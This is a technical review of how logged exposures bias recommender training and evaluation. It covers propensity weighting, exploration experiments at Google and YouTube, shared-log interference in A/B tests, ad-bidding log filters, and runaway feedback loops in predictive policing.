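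KuaiRec ran a more controlled test by hiding parts of the complete table. It revealed user-video pairs at random, or favoured popular videos, or favoured videos the users had liked, and then compared recommenders that ask users questions. The ranking of the recommenders changed with both the rule for revealing pairs and the number of pairs revealed at random, so even an unbiased random sample can mislead if it is small.

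### Propensity weighting on random items

Schnabel and colleagues ran the classic test of propensity weighting for recommenders. They divided each rating's error by the probability that the user would supply that rating. This probability replaces the logging policy's propensity when users choose which items to rate.

They first checked the idea on film ratings they had filled in artificially, so they knew the true ratings. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to films whose true rating was one star, and another gave five stars to films whose true rating was four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Since people seldom rate films they dislike, the simulated log contained few one-star ratings, and a plain average over it estimated the errors as 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. IPS with the true propensities recovered both errors almost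 exactly.

They then trained a matrix factorisation model, which predicts ratings from a short list of numbers for each user and item, on the ratings people had chosen to give. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 on the random songs of Yahoo! R3, but only from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat.

Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities differently for the two datasets. For Coat, they used features of the users and coats. For Yahoo, they made the propensity depend only on the number of stars, and used 5% of the random ratings to learn how often each number occurs when songs are picked at random. With the shares above, five-star ratings would get about an eighth of the weight that their frequency in the log would give them. Much of the Yahoo gain could therefore come from lowering all the predictions, which reduces squared error but doesn't necessarily change which song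 ranks first.

Later comparisons fit this explanation. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) used no random ratings to estimate propensities and measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. *Debias Can Be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured recall, here the share of a user's liked items that the model places in its top five.

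| Measure on random or complete data | Dataset | No weights | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (lower is better) | Yahoo! R3 | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | Coat | 1.202 | 1.093 |
| AUC | Yahoo! R3 | 0.682 | 0.690 |
| AUC | Coat | 0.762 | 0.758 |
| AUC | KuaiRec | 0.835 | 0.836 |
| Recall in the top five | Yahoo! R3 | 1.31% | 0.95% |
| Recall in the top five | KuaiRec | 2.57% | 2.66% |

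More elaborate corrections did somewhat better in the AUC comparison. The best of 21 earlier methods gained 0.022 over the uncorrected model on Yahoo, 0.008 on Coat and 0.007 on KuaiRec. *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024) also found gains of less than 2% from IPS on Yahoo and Coat. However, IPS did improve on the uncorrected models in *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025), which trained models on the policy-chosen part of KuaiRand and tested them on the random part.

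Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in how most studies use random exposures. In Yahoo! R3, each user in the test rated ten random songs, and the usual recall measure counts how many of the liked ones a model ranks among the top five of those ten. On average, that corresponds to the top 500 of all 1,000 songs, far more than users would normally scroll through. Their alternative ranks the whole catalogue and counts how many of the liked random songs reach the overall top five. On KuaiRec, where the complete table gives the true ranking of the methods, the usual measure ranked DNS first out of five, although it was last. The alternative ranked DNS last and matched the true order of the others, except that it tied two methods whose true recall was almost equal.

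AutoDebias, which also learns from random exposures, had the highest recall on both datasets, at 5.50% on Yahoo and 3.17% on KuaiRec. DNS, which does not use such data, came close on Yahoo at 4.90% but fell below the uncorrected model on KuaiRec.

### Learning from a small random sample

A random sample is usually too small to train a good recommender on its own. When Sani and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the random ratings alone, its AUC was 0.676 on Coat and 0.614 on Yahoo. Adding the ordinary ratings raised the AUC to 0.749 and 0.631, but the ordinary ratings greatly outnumber the random ones, so their bias dominates.

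Epsilon non-Greedy, the method Sani and colleagues proposed, trains two networks instead. A small teacher learns from random exposures only. A larger student learns from all the data, with a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher about pairs that nobody has observed:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\ell(\hat r_{\text{student}},r)+\frac{\gamma}{|D^u|}\sum_{D^u}\ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat r_{\text{student}},\hat r_{\text{teacher}})$$

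Here $D$ is the set of observed pairs, $D^u$ is the set of unobserved pairs, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best version reached an AUC of 0.837 on Coat and 0.787 on Yahoo.

Sani and colleagues then simulated a feedback loop by dividing the training data into 20 batches. In each round, the current model scored the ordinary entries in a batch, and only the highest-scoring ones went into the next model's training data. About 5% of the data in each batch was random. The best AUC fell to 0.797 and 0.769. Having fewer random ratings may explain part of that drop. In a separate comparison, the researchers approximated Thompson sampling by randomly switching off parts of the network, which made the model's choices less predictable. The AUC rose in all eight settings, by 0.005 to 0.101.

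This test covers more than one round, but it uses existing ratings, so the model can only show users items they have already rated, and their tastes can't change in response.

The underlying lotteries have the same limitation. Each took place once, and KuaiRand's lasted 17 days. They measure how biased the data were at that time, but not whether the bias grew as the operator retrained the model. Measuring that growth would take a separate lottery for each generation of the model. Those lotteries could also show how fast exposure accumulates, which DPR has to assume.

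Kuaishou now has a system that could supply such a series. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent mechanism that occasionally inserts a random video at a random position in the feed. One part of the model learns from ordinary exposures, and another learns from the random ones and produces the final scores. Where the first part predicts a response more accurately, training pulls the second part's internal features towards those of the first. In Epsilon non-Greedy, by contrast, the network trained on random data guides the one trained on everything. Zhang and colleagues report that their method significantly improved long-term engagement and the variety of users' interests in live A/B tests. They used the random exposures to train the model rather than to track the bias over time.

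### Live exploration at Google

Exploration means deliberately showing items whose value is uncertain, though they need not be chosen uniformly at random. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why an ordinary A/B test may miss its benefits. If exploration in one group helps a new video find an audience, the other group can see that video too. Both groups' models also learn from the same pooled logs. Su and colleagues, who work at Google, designed experiments to prevent both kinds of leakage between the groups on a short-video platform with billions of users.

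The researchers divided the catalogue as well as the users to stop videos crossing between groups, so 5% of users saw only 5% of the videos. The exploring group had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. A video became ineligible for those slots after a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it received afterwards. The number of videos with more than 100 further positive responses within a week was 119% higher than in the control group, and the number with more than 10 million within three months was 54% higher.

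A bigger supply of successful videos may not make viewers happier, so Su and colleagues tested the connection by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and fell further when more was hidden. The researchers infer that enlarging the catalogue would raise the number, but note that the benefit could level off.

In the most relevant experiment for logged data, Su and colleagues gave one group of users the usual recommendations and another group recommendations from a ranker that used Thompson sampling. They trained a separate model on each group's log, then served both models without exploration, so any difference in results had to come from the training data. The model trained on the exploratory log was less uncertain and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months. This is direct evidence that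 exploration produces better logs, but it doesn't show how much exploration worsened recommendations for the users who supplied the exploratory log.

In another six-week test, Su and colleagues used a ranker with built-in Thompson sampling for 0.3% of traffic. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Exploration therefore did no visible net harm in this case. Su and colleagues suggest that users of this platform particularly like fresh videos, so a shop or a film service might not see the same result.

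### Trying new items with a limit on losses

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, asked how an operator can introduce items the old policy has never shown while limiting the loss of reward. Their first method trains a policy and requires the lower end of the uncertainty range for its estimated value to stay above 95% of the old policy's value. In a simulation based on MovieLens, the method never broke this limit, but it hardly ever chose new items, which do not appear in the log.

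Their second method, DEPSUE, spreads the learning over several deployments and applies the limit to their average. If $C$ is the minimum acceptable value, deployment $k$ must satisfy

$$V(\pi_k)\;\ge\;kC-\sum_{j<k}V(\pi_j)$$

with high probability. If the first deployment earns 105% of the old policy's reward and the limit is 95%, the second may fall to 85%. Early gains thus pay for later experiments, although the users who benefit may not be the ones who bear the cost.

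Kiyohara and colleagues tested DEPSUE on a simulated log built from labelled documents, with 8,000 labels as familiar items and 2,000 as new ones. They compared it with a policy that follows the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new item at random. Each cell gives the reward relative to the old policy, then the share of choices that were new items.

| Old policy | 5% lottery | DEPSUE, one deployment | DEPSUE, five deployments |
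|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 99.2%, 5.0% | 109.4%, 9.1% | 103.2%, 10.8% |
| Medium | 98.4%, 5.0% | 109.9%, 3.2% | 101.0%, 6.7% |
| Near-optimal | 97.8%, 5.0% | 103.8%, 1.1% | 96.8%, 2.4% |

Two standard off-policy methods without the limit lost between 16% and 44% of the reward and broke the limit in every run. With a poor or medium old policy, DEPSUE beat the lottery on both measures over five deployments. With a near-optimal old policy, the lottery tried twice as many new items as DEPSUE and left users slightly better off, and DEPSUE broke the limit in two of 30 runs.

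## Live experiments on large platforms

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google applied off-policy correction to YouTube, at a time when few live tests of the method had been published. The model selected candidate videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate ranking model chose which candidates users saw on the homepage or beside the video they were watching. A recommendation earned no reward if the user ignored it; otherwise, the reward included what the user did over the next four to ten hours.

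### YouTube's corrected policy gradient

The training log mixed choices by earlier versions of the model with choices by quite different recommenders. Without correction, the policy gradient leads to the same result as copying clicked exposures, with each item's new probability proportional to its old probability times its reward. Chen and colleagues simulated this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and a logging policy that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. By the formula, uncorrected training gives the best and worst items the same probability, 4.5%, and raises the average reward from 4 points to 5.5. Always showing the best item would earn 10. With importance weights, the simulated policy found the best item.

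The corrected gradient, with $R$ as the total reward that follows an action, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\Big]$$

This is an approximation because $R$ includes rewards from later recommendations, which the old policies also chose. An exact correction would multiply the ratios for all of those recommendations, and the product could become enormous. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current action, accepting a small bias to reduce variance.

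They could not log the propensities because they didn't control all the recommenders that filled the log, and some of those were deterministic. Instead, they estimated the propensities by adding a second output layer, or head, to the neural network. The network condenses a user's history into a list of numbers. One head uses this list to compute the new policy's probabilities, and the other uses it to predict what the mix of old systems would have recommended. The policy head learns only from videos that earned a reward, but the second head learns from every logged video, since leaving out the unrewarded ones would distort the propensities. Training the second head does not change the shared list of numbers. If one deterministic system always picks video A for a certain kind of user and another always picks video B, the estimate treats the log as a random choice between the two.

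### Recommending a whole page

The standard correction trains the policy to pick one best item, but YouTube shows many videos at once. Chen and colleagues modelled a page as $K$ independent draws from the policy with duplicates removed, and assumed that a user responds to at most one video and that its value doesn't depend on the others. A video with probability $\pi$ then appears on the page with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Putting this probability into the gradient in place of $\pi$ multiplies each update by

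$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

For $K=16$, the value they used, the multiplier falls steeply as a video becomes more likely:

| Probability per draw | Chance of appearing on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 97.2% | 0.56 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 0.0005 |

When the policy rarely draws a good video, training pushes its probability up almost 16 times as strongly as under the standard correction. Once that probability reaches 20%, the video already appears on nearly every page, so training almost stops pushing it up and other good videos can gain probability.

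If the three-item shop gets a second slot and knows that the click rates for A, B and C are 10%, 12% and 15%, the standard correction still drives C's probability towards 100%, leaving A and B with almost the same probability. With the top-K correction and $K=2$, the best policy gives A a probability of 20%, B 33% and C 47%, so the shop can still tell that B should fill the second slot.

### The results on YouTube

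Chen and colleagues tested the changes in A/B tests lasting several days each:

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exploratory data from 5% of users | The same amount of ordinary data | +0.07% | not given |
| Standard correction | No correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, $K=16$ | Standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| $K=1$ | $K=16$ | −0.66% | not given |
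| $K=2$ | $K=16$ | −0.35% | not given |
| Raising the weight cap from about 20 to about 148 | Cap of about 20 | −0.52% | not given |

These effects cannot be added up because each successful change went into production before the next test, and the improved system then generated the training data for the next one.

For the exploration test, the researchers set aside two groups, each with 5% of users. One group received the usual recommendations, and the other received recommendations sampled at random from the policy's probabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each group's data, combined with data from the remaining 90% of users. Only one in 19 users in the second model's data had received exploratory recommendations, so a gain of only 0.07% is unsurprising. Sampling recommendations without changing the training data had made no significant difference to viewing time.

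The standard correction reduced copying, nearly tripling the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old model's favourites. Users also viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues suggest is a sign that they enjoyed the result more. But total viewing time hardly changed, so users spent slightly less time on each video and may have given up on more of them. The clear gain in viewing time came from the top-K correction, which is designed to fit the training to a full page. Going back to $K=1$ later lost most of that gain, which makes the result more convincing.

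The loss from raising the cap fits the theory of importance weighting. With a cap of 148, one chance success on a rarely shown video can count 148 times, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to such successes. Neither normalising the weights nor penalising distance from the old policy improved results further on YouTube.

### Correcting for a whole session

A song can receive credit for likes that come later in a listening session, although the old policy chose the later songs too. In July 2026, researchers at the Russian company VK tried to correct for this. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, multiply the probability ratios of up to ten consecutive recommendations:

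$$w_t=\min\Big\{c,\;\prod_{j=t}^{t+9}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_j\mid x_j)}{\hat\pi_0(a_j\mid x_j)}\Big\}$$

The product ends early if the session does. Here $\hat\pi_0$ is an estimate of the logging policy, and the cap $c$ is 0.5. If the new policy is 20% less likely than the old one to choose each of ten songs, the weight is 0.11. If it is 20% more likely to choose each, the product is 6.2, and the cap reduces the weight to 0.5.

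The new policy begins as a copy of the estimated old one, so every ratio starts at 1 and, because the cap is below 1, every weight starts at the cap. The method divides by the sum of the weights, so the cap's size makes no difference at that point. From then on, the correction can reduce the influence of song sequences that the new policy has become less likely to produce, but it cannot raise any sequence's weight above the cap.

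Matveev and colleagues tested the method only offline, on a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. The doubly robust estimate of the reward per session was 0.613 for the policy gradient without correction, 0.625 with one ratio, 0.631 with ten and 0.630 with fifteen. About two thirds of the improvement came from the single ratio that YouTube had used. Imitating the songs that listeners liked or finished gave 0.618, more than the uncorrected policy gradient.

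The small advantage of ten ratios over one depends on how well the estimator works. The estimate from importance weighting alone was 1.47 for the best policy, two and a half times what the old policy had earned. The doubly robust version relies on a model of listeners' reactions trained on the same logs. Raising the cap from 0.5 to 10 left the doubly robust estimate unchanged but lowered the importance-weighted one to 1.16. Matveev and colleagues name the lack of an A/B test as the study's main limitation.

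### When a model's own exposures help

Training on its own exposures does not always harm a recommender. In a 2025 test at Kuaishou, a model trained without them did worse. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes two versions of a model with half a billion parameters, both trained with GBPO, the method that limits how strongly training pushes against unlikely failures. In one version, reinforcement learning used only videos that the older multi-stage pipeline had shown. The other version's data also included videos shown by OneRec, which by then served 25% of traffic, and some of these came from the model being tested. Both versions used about the same amount of data.

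The changes on the main Kuaishou app, relative to the previous OneRec model, were as follows:

| Measure | Older pipeline's exposures only | OneRec's exposures included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Time watching videos | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Video views | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, views went from −2.23% to +0.58% and comments from −4.86% to +5.07%.

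One likely reason is that the model's own exposures reveal its mistakes, which is the usual argument for on-policy data. If OneRec overrates a video that the older pipeline would never show, only OneRec's log can contain the dislikes. The reinforcement learning also scored OneRec's choices by viewing time and explicit dislikes instead of treating every choice as correct. In the ABPO experiments, by contrast, three other ways of updating a model on its own log usually lowered its top-five accuracy. Whether a model's own log is harmful therefore depends on how training uses the outcomes. It also depends on the other data, and OneRec still had many exposures that it hadn't chosen.

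The test does not fully isolate the effect of where the exposures came from. The team knew the old probabilities for OneRec's exposures but not for the older pipeline's, so the version that used OneRec's exposures also had better information for GBPO. Both versions also continued separate supervised training on the stream of exposures, so both still learned from the platform's recent choices.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The OneRec team later compared what the report describes as the same setting with the same baseline again. Video views on the main app rose by a similar 0.65%, but comments rose by only 0.94%, down from 6.39% in the earlier comparison.

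### Fewer views for new videos

One result in the same report looks like a harmful feedback loop. In a separate group with 1% of traffic, Kuaishou switched off caching and sent every request to a larger OneRec-V2 model. On the main app, likes rose by 15.0% and comments by 29.2%, but views of new videos fell by 44.7%. Views of new videos also fell on Kuaishou Lite, by 36.7%. Cluster density, which the team also regards as a warning sign, rose by 11.7% on the main app and 7.9% on Kuaishou Lite.

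Self-training might have contributed, but this comparison cannot show it because no version of OneRec-V2 was trained without its own exposures. The comparison was with OneRec-V1, which had a different architecture and learned from a reward model instead of users' viewing times. Sending every request to one model may also have removed new videos that other parts of the platform would have supplied. The group had only 1% of traffic, so its exposures could make up only a small part of the platform's log, and the narrower selection had little opportunity to affect later training.

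To find the cause, Kuaishou could serve two separate groups entirely with OneRec-V2, train only one of the two models on OneRec's exposures, and count the views of new videos in both groups. The earlier test varied the exposures, but the published results don't include views of new videos, so they don't show whether the gains in comments and likes came at the expense of those views.

### How a shared log distorts an A/B test

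An A/B test is supposed to show how each algorithm would perform if everyone used it. The results can be misleading when both algorithms train on the combined logs of the two groups.

Suppose the three-item shop has too little data on C and tests two policies. A greedy policy always shows the item with the best measured click rate. An exploring policy does the same for 95% of its visitors and shows the other 5% a random item. If each policy learned only from its own log, the greedy policy would stay with B and get 120 clicks per 1,000 exposures, while the exploring policy would discover C and get 148.7. With a shared log, the greedy policy learns about C from the other group's random exposures, shows it to all its visitors and gets 150. In the test, the greedy policy leads by 1.3 clicks per 1,000 exposures, although with separate logs it would trail by 28.7.

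Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They argue that a good test should let each algorithm learn from its own choices, as it will after launch, but keep it from learning from the other algorithm's choices. Early citations list the paper under another of its authors, David Holtz.

Brennan and colleagues' evidence from a real system comes from a test that increased the amount of recently published content shown in 25% of countries. Control countries also began to see more of it if their users' tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries, even though their algorithm had not changed. There was almost no such relationship among the treated countries. This pattern would be expected if the shared model had learned from the treated countries' data which new items people liked. Brennan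 and colleagues caution that the analysis compares countries before and during the test and isn't fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might also have changed together for other reasons.

Their simulation, adapted from Chaney and colleagues' design, can compare each algorithm's result with how it performs alone. In the worst cases, the shared log inflated the rate at which users took up recommendations nearly tenfold.

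*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies when a biased estimate can still identify the better algorithm. It measures regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best item. A greedy algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to the length of the test, $T$, but stays below a constant when the algorithm shares data with an exploring one. The exploring algorithm still loses reward by exploring, so its regret grows like $\log T$. The test then wrongly favours the greedy algorithm and makes the gap between the two look far smaller than it is.

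The error doesn't arise when the worse algorithm's flaw is that it explores too much. Its random choices lower its results with or without a shared log, so the test still ranks it second.

Li and colleagues propose a check that companies can run while launching a new system, as they raise its share of traffic in steps. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test may have picked the wrong system. In the shop, moving from an even split to 90% greedy would reduce the random exposures from 25 to 5 per 1,000 visitors. Both policies would then take longer to discover C, and total clicks would drop. The theory assumes that click rates stay fixed, so an operator would also have to rule out a seasonal decline.

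In YouTube's tests of the standard correction, Chen and colleagues gave the new model only a small share of users, and it learned almost entirely from what the production model had shown. The results are good evidence of how well the new model learned from another model's log, but they don't show how it would perform after months of learning from its own.

### Separating the two groups

One solution is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data, as Su and colleagues did in their exploration experiments at Google. But each algorithm then has less training data than it would after launch, which may reduce one's performance more than the other's.

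Brennan and colleagues' simplest model shows the trade-off. Let $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ be the value of the data that the control and treatment algorithms generate, and assume that both algorithms can use any data equally well. Let $w$ be the average strength with which users' data affect one another's recommendations. In a test with two equal groups, the estimated benefit of the treatment is then wrong by about

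$$w\,(\gamma_0-\gamma_1)$$

If the control algorithm generates better data, the treatment looks better than it is. Splitting the log only halves this error, because each algorithm then learns from half the users and the test captures only half the difference in data quality. Another option is to assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to the same algorithm. The fraction of the original error that remains then equals the fraction of learning that crosses between clusters, so clustering leaves less error than splitting when that fraction is below half.

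In the main simulation, splitting both the catalogue and the users reduced the error most, followed by splitting the log and then clustering. However, clustering avoided the new errors that come from having less data or fewer items.

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, keeps all the data but weights them differently for each algorithm. A classifier estimates the probability $e(x)$ that a record $x$ came from the treatment group. If a share $p$ of users is in that group, the weights for training the two models are

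$$w_{\text{treatment}}=\frac{e(x)}{p},\qquad w_{\text{control}}=\frac{1-e(x)}{1-p}$$

Si's example is a video platform that ranks videos by the predicted chance that users finish them and the predicted watch time. A treatment that gives more importance to watch time will show more long videos, and these enter both models' training data. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and long videos make up 60% of what the treatment shows and 30% of what the control shows. Long videos then make up 45% of the pooled log. A long video in that log has a two-thirds chance of coming from the treatment group, so it gets a weight of 1.33 in the treatment model's training and 0.67 in the control's. With these weights, long videos make up 60% of the treatment model's training data and 30% of the control's, the same shares that each group was shown.

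In the shop, this would also stop the greedy policy from learning about C at the other group's expense, because every record of C comes from the exploring policy and so has zero weight in the greedy policy's training. Si proves that, when the weights are accurate, no other weighting that restores the right proportions has lower variance. However, the tests were simulations, and Brennan and colleagues warn that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

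### Filtering an advertising log

In online advertising, a model's bid also affects whether it gets any data at all. In real-time bidding, an exchange auctions each advertising slot as a page or app loads. A bidder's model chooses an ad and a price, and only a winning bid produces a record of whether the user clicked. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, September 2026), from the Seoul advertising company Dable, presents a method for this setting.

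Their bid-aware filter keeps a record from the control model only if the new model would have made a similar decision. It computes two disagreement scores:

$$d_{\text{ad}}=\frac{\text{new model's rank of the chosen ad}}{\text{number of candidate ads}},\qquad d_{\text{bid}}=\frac{\max(b_{\text{control}}-b_{\text{new}},\,0)}{b_{\text{control}}}$$

Ranks start at zero, so $d_{\text{ad}}$ is zero when both models would choose the same ad. The bid score $d_{\text{bid}}$ is zero when the new model would have bid at least as much as the control model, since it would then also have won the auction. The filter keeps a record if $d_{\text{ad}}<k$ and $d_{\text{bid}}<l$. Suppose the control model chose an ad that the new model ranks fourth among 30, and bid 100 where the new model would bid 70. Then $d_{\text{ad}}$ is 0.1 and $d_{\text{bid}}$ is 0.3, so the filter keeps the record if both limits are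 0.5 but drops it if either is 0.05. Setting both limits to 1 keeps the whole shared log, while setting either to zero leaves only the new model's own records.

In a simulation, Oh and colleagues compared each trained model with a reference model that had served all the traffic, so its log was free of interference. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, in thousandths, was 6.61 with the full shared log and 0.80 with a split log. It fell to 0.51 when the filter kept only records where both models would have chosen the same ad, which made up 22% of the control's log. The strict filter gave a lower divergence than the split log in all ten runs. Loosening the filter by setting the ad limit at 0.5 raised the divergence to 2.87, which was worse than discarding all the control's data. The bid limit made little difference because the control model had bid more in only 7.3%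 of its records.

The live test covered one advertiser on one exchange. The new model first served all the traffic for two days, which produced the reference. It then split the traffic equally with the old model for two days. Finally, five versions ran side by side for three days. Cost per click is in local currency.

| Training data | Cost per click | 95% interval | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
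| Reference | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 | 1.19% |
| Shared log | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 | 3.13% |
| Split log | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 | 2.58% |
| Strict bid filter only | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 | 1.97% |
| Both limits at 0.5 | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 | 0.79% |

The aim was to match the reference, so the shared log's low cost and high click rate count as errors. Both filters came closer to the reference on both measures than the shared or split log did.

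This is weak evidence that the filters work. The reference's interval for cost per click overlaps with all the others. The split log contained no records from the old model, yet its cost per click was almost as far from the reference as the shared log's. Something other than interference must have caused that gap, perhaps chance, the smaller dataset or the different days on which the reference had trained. The two experiments also favour different filters. The strict bid filter did best on cost in the live test but no better than the shared log in the simulation (6.82 against 6.61), and the live test left out the filter that had done best in the simulation. Oh and colleagues conclude that the best limits depend on the setting, but with intervals this wide, chance could produce the same disagreement.

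A filter that makes a test fairer may work poorly for training after launch, because it removes the records on which the models disagree. The new model could often learn from those records about ads it would not have chosen.

### Relying less on past exposure

A model trained on a reweighted or filtered log can still rely on historical click rates. To limit that reliance, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues propose representation curriculum, which trains the model in two stages. The first stage uses only content signals, such as price. The second adds the historical signals but can penalise the model for moving away from what it learned in the first.

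For a linear model with one content signal, the penalty has a simple effect on that signal's final weight:

$$w(\mu)=w_{\text{full}}+\frac{\mu}{a+\mu}\,(w_{\text{content}}-w_{\text{full}})$$

Here $w_{\text{full}}$ is the weight from ordinary training on all signals, $w_{\text{content}}$ is the weight from training on content alone, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $a$ is larger when the content signal varies more independently of the historical signals. If $w_{\text{full}}$ is 0.2, $w_{\text{content}}$ is 0.8, and $\mu$ equals $a$, the result is 0.5.

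In an offline test on MovieLens ratings, an ordinary model predicted whether users would like a film with an AUC of 0.678. When the researchers removed the historical signals, as if every film were new, the AUC fell to 0.580. Training in two stages without a penalty raised the AUC without historical signals to 0.620, and adding a penalty on changed predictions raised it to 0.661, about the same as a model trained on content alone. With historical signals, the model trained with the penalty still had an AUC of 0.664.

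The result was weaker on a web-search dataset, where greatly reducing the importance of the dominant historical signal barely improved the ranking of pages without a user history. Training the first 100 of 2,000 decision trees on content alone cut the signal's importance score by 77%, but ranking quality for those pages, measured by NDCG, rose only from 0.4049 to 0.4061.

eBay then ran a randomised live A/B test in sponsored search for about two weeks. The new ranker had the same training data and capacity as the old one, but its first training stage hid a single powerful signal based on each item's history. The number of times items appeared in search results rose by 0.33% for those that had never sold, and by 0.50% for those that were also newly listed. It did not change for items that had never appeared before, although these have the least history of all. Other historical signals remained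 in use, which may explain this.

The share of listings that sold within a fixed period rose by 2.25% overall, by 1.31% for new listings and by 4.35% for listings from new sellers. Total transactions and revenue stayed about the same. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues warn that some figures for smaller groups are uncertain. Items with very high past sales also gained exposure, while moderately established items lost it. Because both rankers learned from the same data, the test doesn't show whether new sellers would gain more or less once the logged data came from the new ranker.

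## Policing, lending and medicine: outcomes seen only where the system acted

Police discover drug offences mostly where they patrol. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns how patients fare only under the treatment they received. In each case, the decision determines which outcomes are observed, as exposure does in a recommender. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes a model feedback loop, in which earlier decisions determine what data the next model gets, from an outcome feedback loop, in which the decision also changes the outcome. The main problem with patrols and loans is missing data, whereas medical alerts also change what happens to the patient.

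### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records from Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of crime-forecasting software, for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that the police records already over-represented. If police had followed its forecasts, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

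That result involves no feedback, because the skew in the forecasts came directly from the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted areas. But a fixed 20% increase does not by itself cause runaway feedback. If the forecast were a simple average of recent counts, the increase could raise it by at most 20%.

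Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's reply that it didn't forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thereby conceded that the records may be biased, but its reply also means that the experiment doesn't describe how customers used the product. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that drug crime was the useful test case because health surveys measure it independently. The experiment's data, much like PredPol's own, also included reports that had not led to an arrest.

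Another objection is that the survey estimates show where drug users live, which may not be where they use drugs. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. The feedback simulation doesn't depend on the survey estimates.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a stronger loop, in which police record crime only where they patrol. The model is an urn with one ball for each logged incident, coloured by district. Every day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it represents. If the officer discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

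When two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, and further patrols never reveal that the districts are alike. When the rates differ, let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The next logged incident comes from district A with probability

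$$\frac{n_A\,\lambda_A}{n_A\,\lambda_A+n_B\,\lambda_B}$$

This is the same multiplication as in the shop that copies clicked exposures, and here too one option ends up with everything. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, B eventually gets all the patrols. A shop wants to end up showing only its best item, but Ensign and colleagues assume that police should divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B only 52%.

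If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and never loses any, A's share typically falls to 10% only after about three trillion logged incidents. Removing old balls speeds this up. In simulations with the Oakland data, each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate PredPol's limited training window. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the area with the most drug crime, although a correct split between it and the runner-up would have given it 57%. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without removing balls, but the crime rates in those two areas differed by about 30%.

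Their remedy is to discard some discoveries. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and logs the incident only if its colour differs from that of the district they patrolled. If $p$ is A's share of the balls, the chances of logging an incident on a given day are

$$\text{A: } p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p), \qquad \text{B: } (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates.

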